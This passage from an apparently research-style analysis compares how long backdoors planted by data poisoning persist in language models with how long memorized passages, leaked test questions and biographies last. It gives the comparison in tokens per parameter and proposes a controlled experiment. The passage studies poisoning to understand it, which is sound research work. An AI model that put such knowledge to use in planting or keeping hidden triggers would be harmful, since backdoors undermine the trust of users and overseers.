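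The tests also differ in how well they detect a small loss. With η*n* = 5, raising *td* from 0.5 to 2 lowers the strength in the formula from 0.91 to 0.71. A graded measure would show this as dilution, but a pass/fail test with a threshold of 0.5 would show no change. Souly and colleagues recorded perplexity throughout training, so they could have seen a large drop in strength, but perplexity may change little once most of a model's output is gibberish.

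The exposures also differ in what they have in common. All 250 poisoned documents supported the same rule, but their random tokens differed, so memorizing one document would not have helped with the others. A model learned a *Hubble* passage mostly from that passage's own copies, and had to store many details to reproduce it. Gao and colleagues show that, in the version of their model with shared parameters, a direction of change survives forgetting if enough examples support it together. A rule common to 250 varied documents could therefore last longer than the exact wording of a text with 250 copies, although no one has compared the two directly.

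The surrounding data may also have erased the texts faster. The trigger's conditional share was 100%, so ordinary documents did not train the model to predict anything else after it. A book passage consists of common words, and every other document that uses those words can change the parameters that store the passage. Competition among the inserted texts is a less likely cause. Wei and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models with only one type of inserted text each (copyright, privacy or test-question material), and each model memorized its texts about as well as the model that had all three.

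### Tokens per parameter

Forgetting may depend on the amount of training relative to model size. Bordt and colleagues found that a model about six times larger needed about six times as many tokens to forget the same amount. If forgetting generally follows this pattern, the number of tokens per parameter should show how far a run has moved from the count rule towards the share rule:

| Material | Model size | Tokens per parameter | Effect of more data at a fixed count |
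|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor | 600 million and 2 billion | 10 to 40 | No clear effect |
| Leaked test questions, 12 copies | 124 million | 20 to 40 | No decline |
| Leaked test questions, 12 copies | 124 million | 40 to about 300 | Accuracy gain disappeared |
| *Hubble* texts | 8 billion | about 12 to 62 | Weaker memorization |
| Invented biographies, 400 appearances | 70 million | about 230 to 910 | Accuracy fell from 87% to 0.5% |

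The leaked questions are the most helpful comparison, because the same material in the same model showed no dilution over a short range and complete dilution over a longer one. The biographies also fit, though the knapsack argument explains them too. The long-run formula depends on a pattern's share of the tokens, so it agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that batch size made little difference.

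To see whether one forgetting rate could explain both main experiments, we can assume that a memory fades to 37% of its strength with every 25 training tokens per parameter. This rate is a guess chosen to match Wei and colleagues' timing runs, in which a 1-billion-parameter model forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training. At this rate, a memory would keep about 5% of its strength after the 75 billion tokens that followed.

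Every compute-optimal model then has the same *td*, 0.8, so the formula predicts a constant count across model sizes. Increasing the data from half to double the compute-optimal amount raises the required count 1.9-fold. This increase is consistent with which backdoors succeeded and which failed, though it is slightly larger than the smallest model's learning curves suggest. For the *Hubble* corpora, the required count rises 2.7-fold in the 8-billion-parameter model and fivefold in the 1-billion-parameter model. One slow forgetting rate could therefore produce both a nearly constant count in the poisoning experiment and visible dilution in *Hubble*.

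The same forgetting rate doesn't fit all the results. OLMo-7B forgot leaked questions considerably faster than this rate implies, and a rate high enough to match that would make the backdoor count rise more than is consistent with the poisoning results. The 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* model is also hard to fit, because its range of tokens per parameter overlaps with that of the backdoor runs. Either its tests detected a modest loss that the backdoor test missed, or models forget particular texts faster than they forget a trigger.

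No experiment has separated these possibilities. One that did would have to insert a backdoor and unique passages into the same corpora, with matching counts and lengths, and train models of one size on amounts of data that differ by a factor of 50 or more. If both kinds of material weakened at the same rate, the length of training would explain most of the disagreement. If the passages weakened and the backdoor did not, the disagreement would have to come from what the model was learning.
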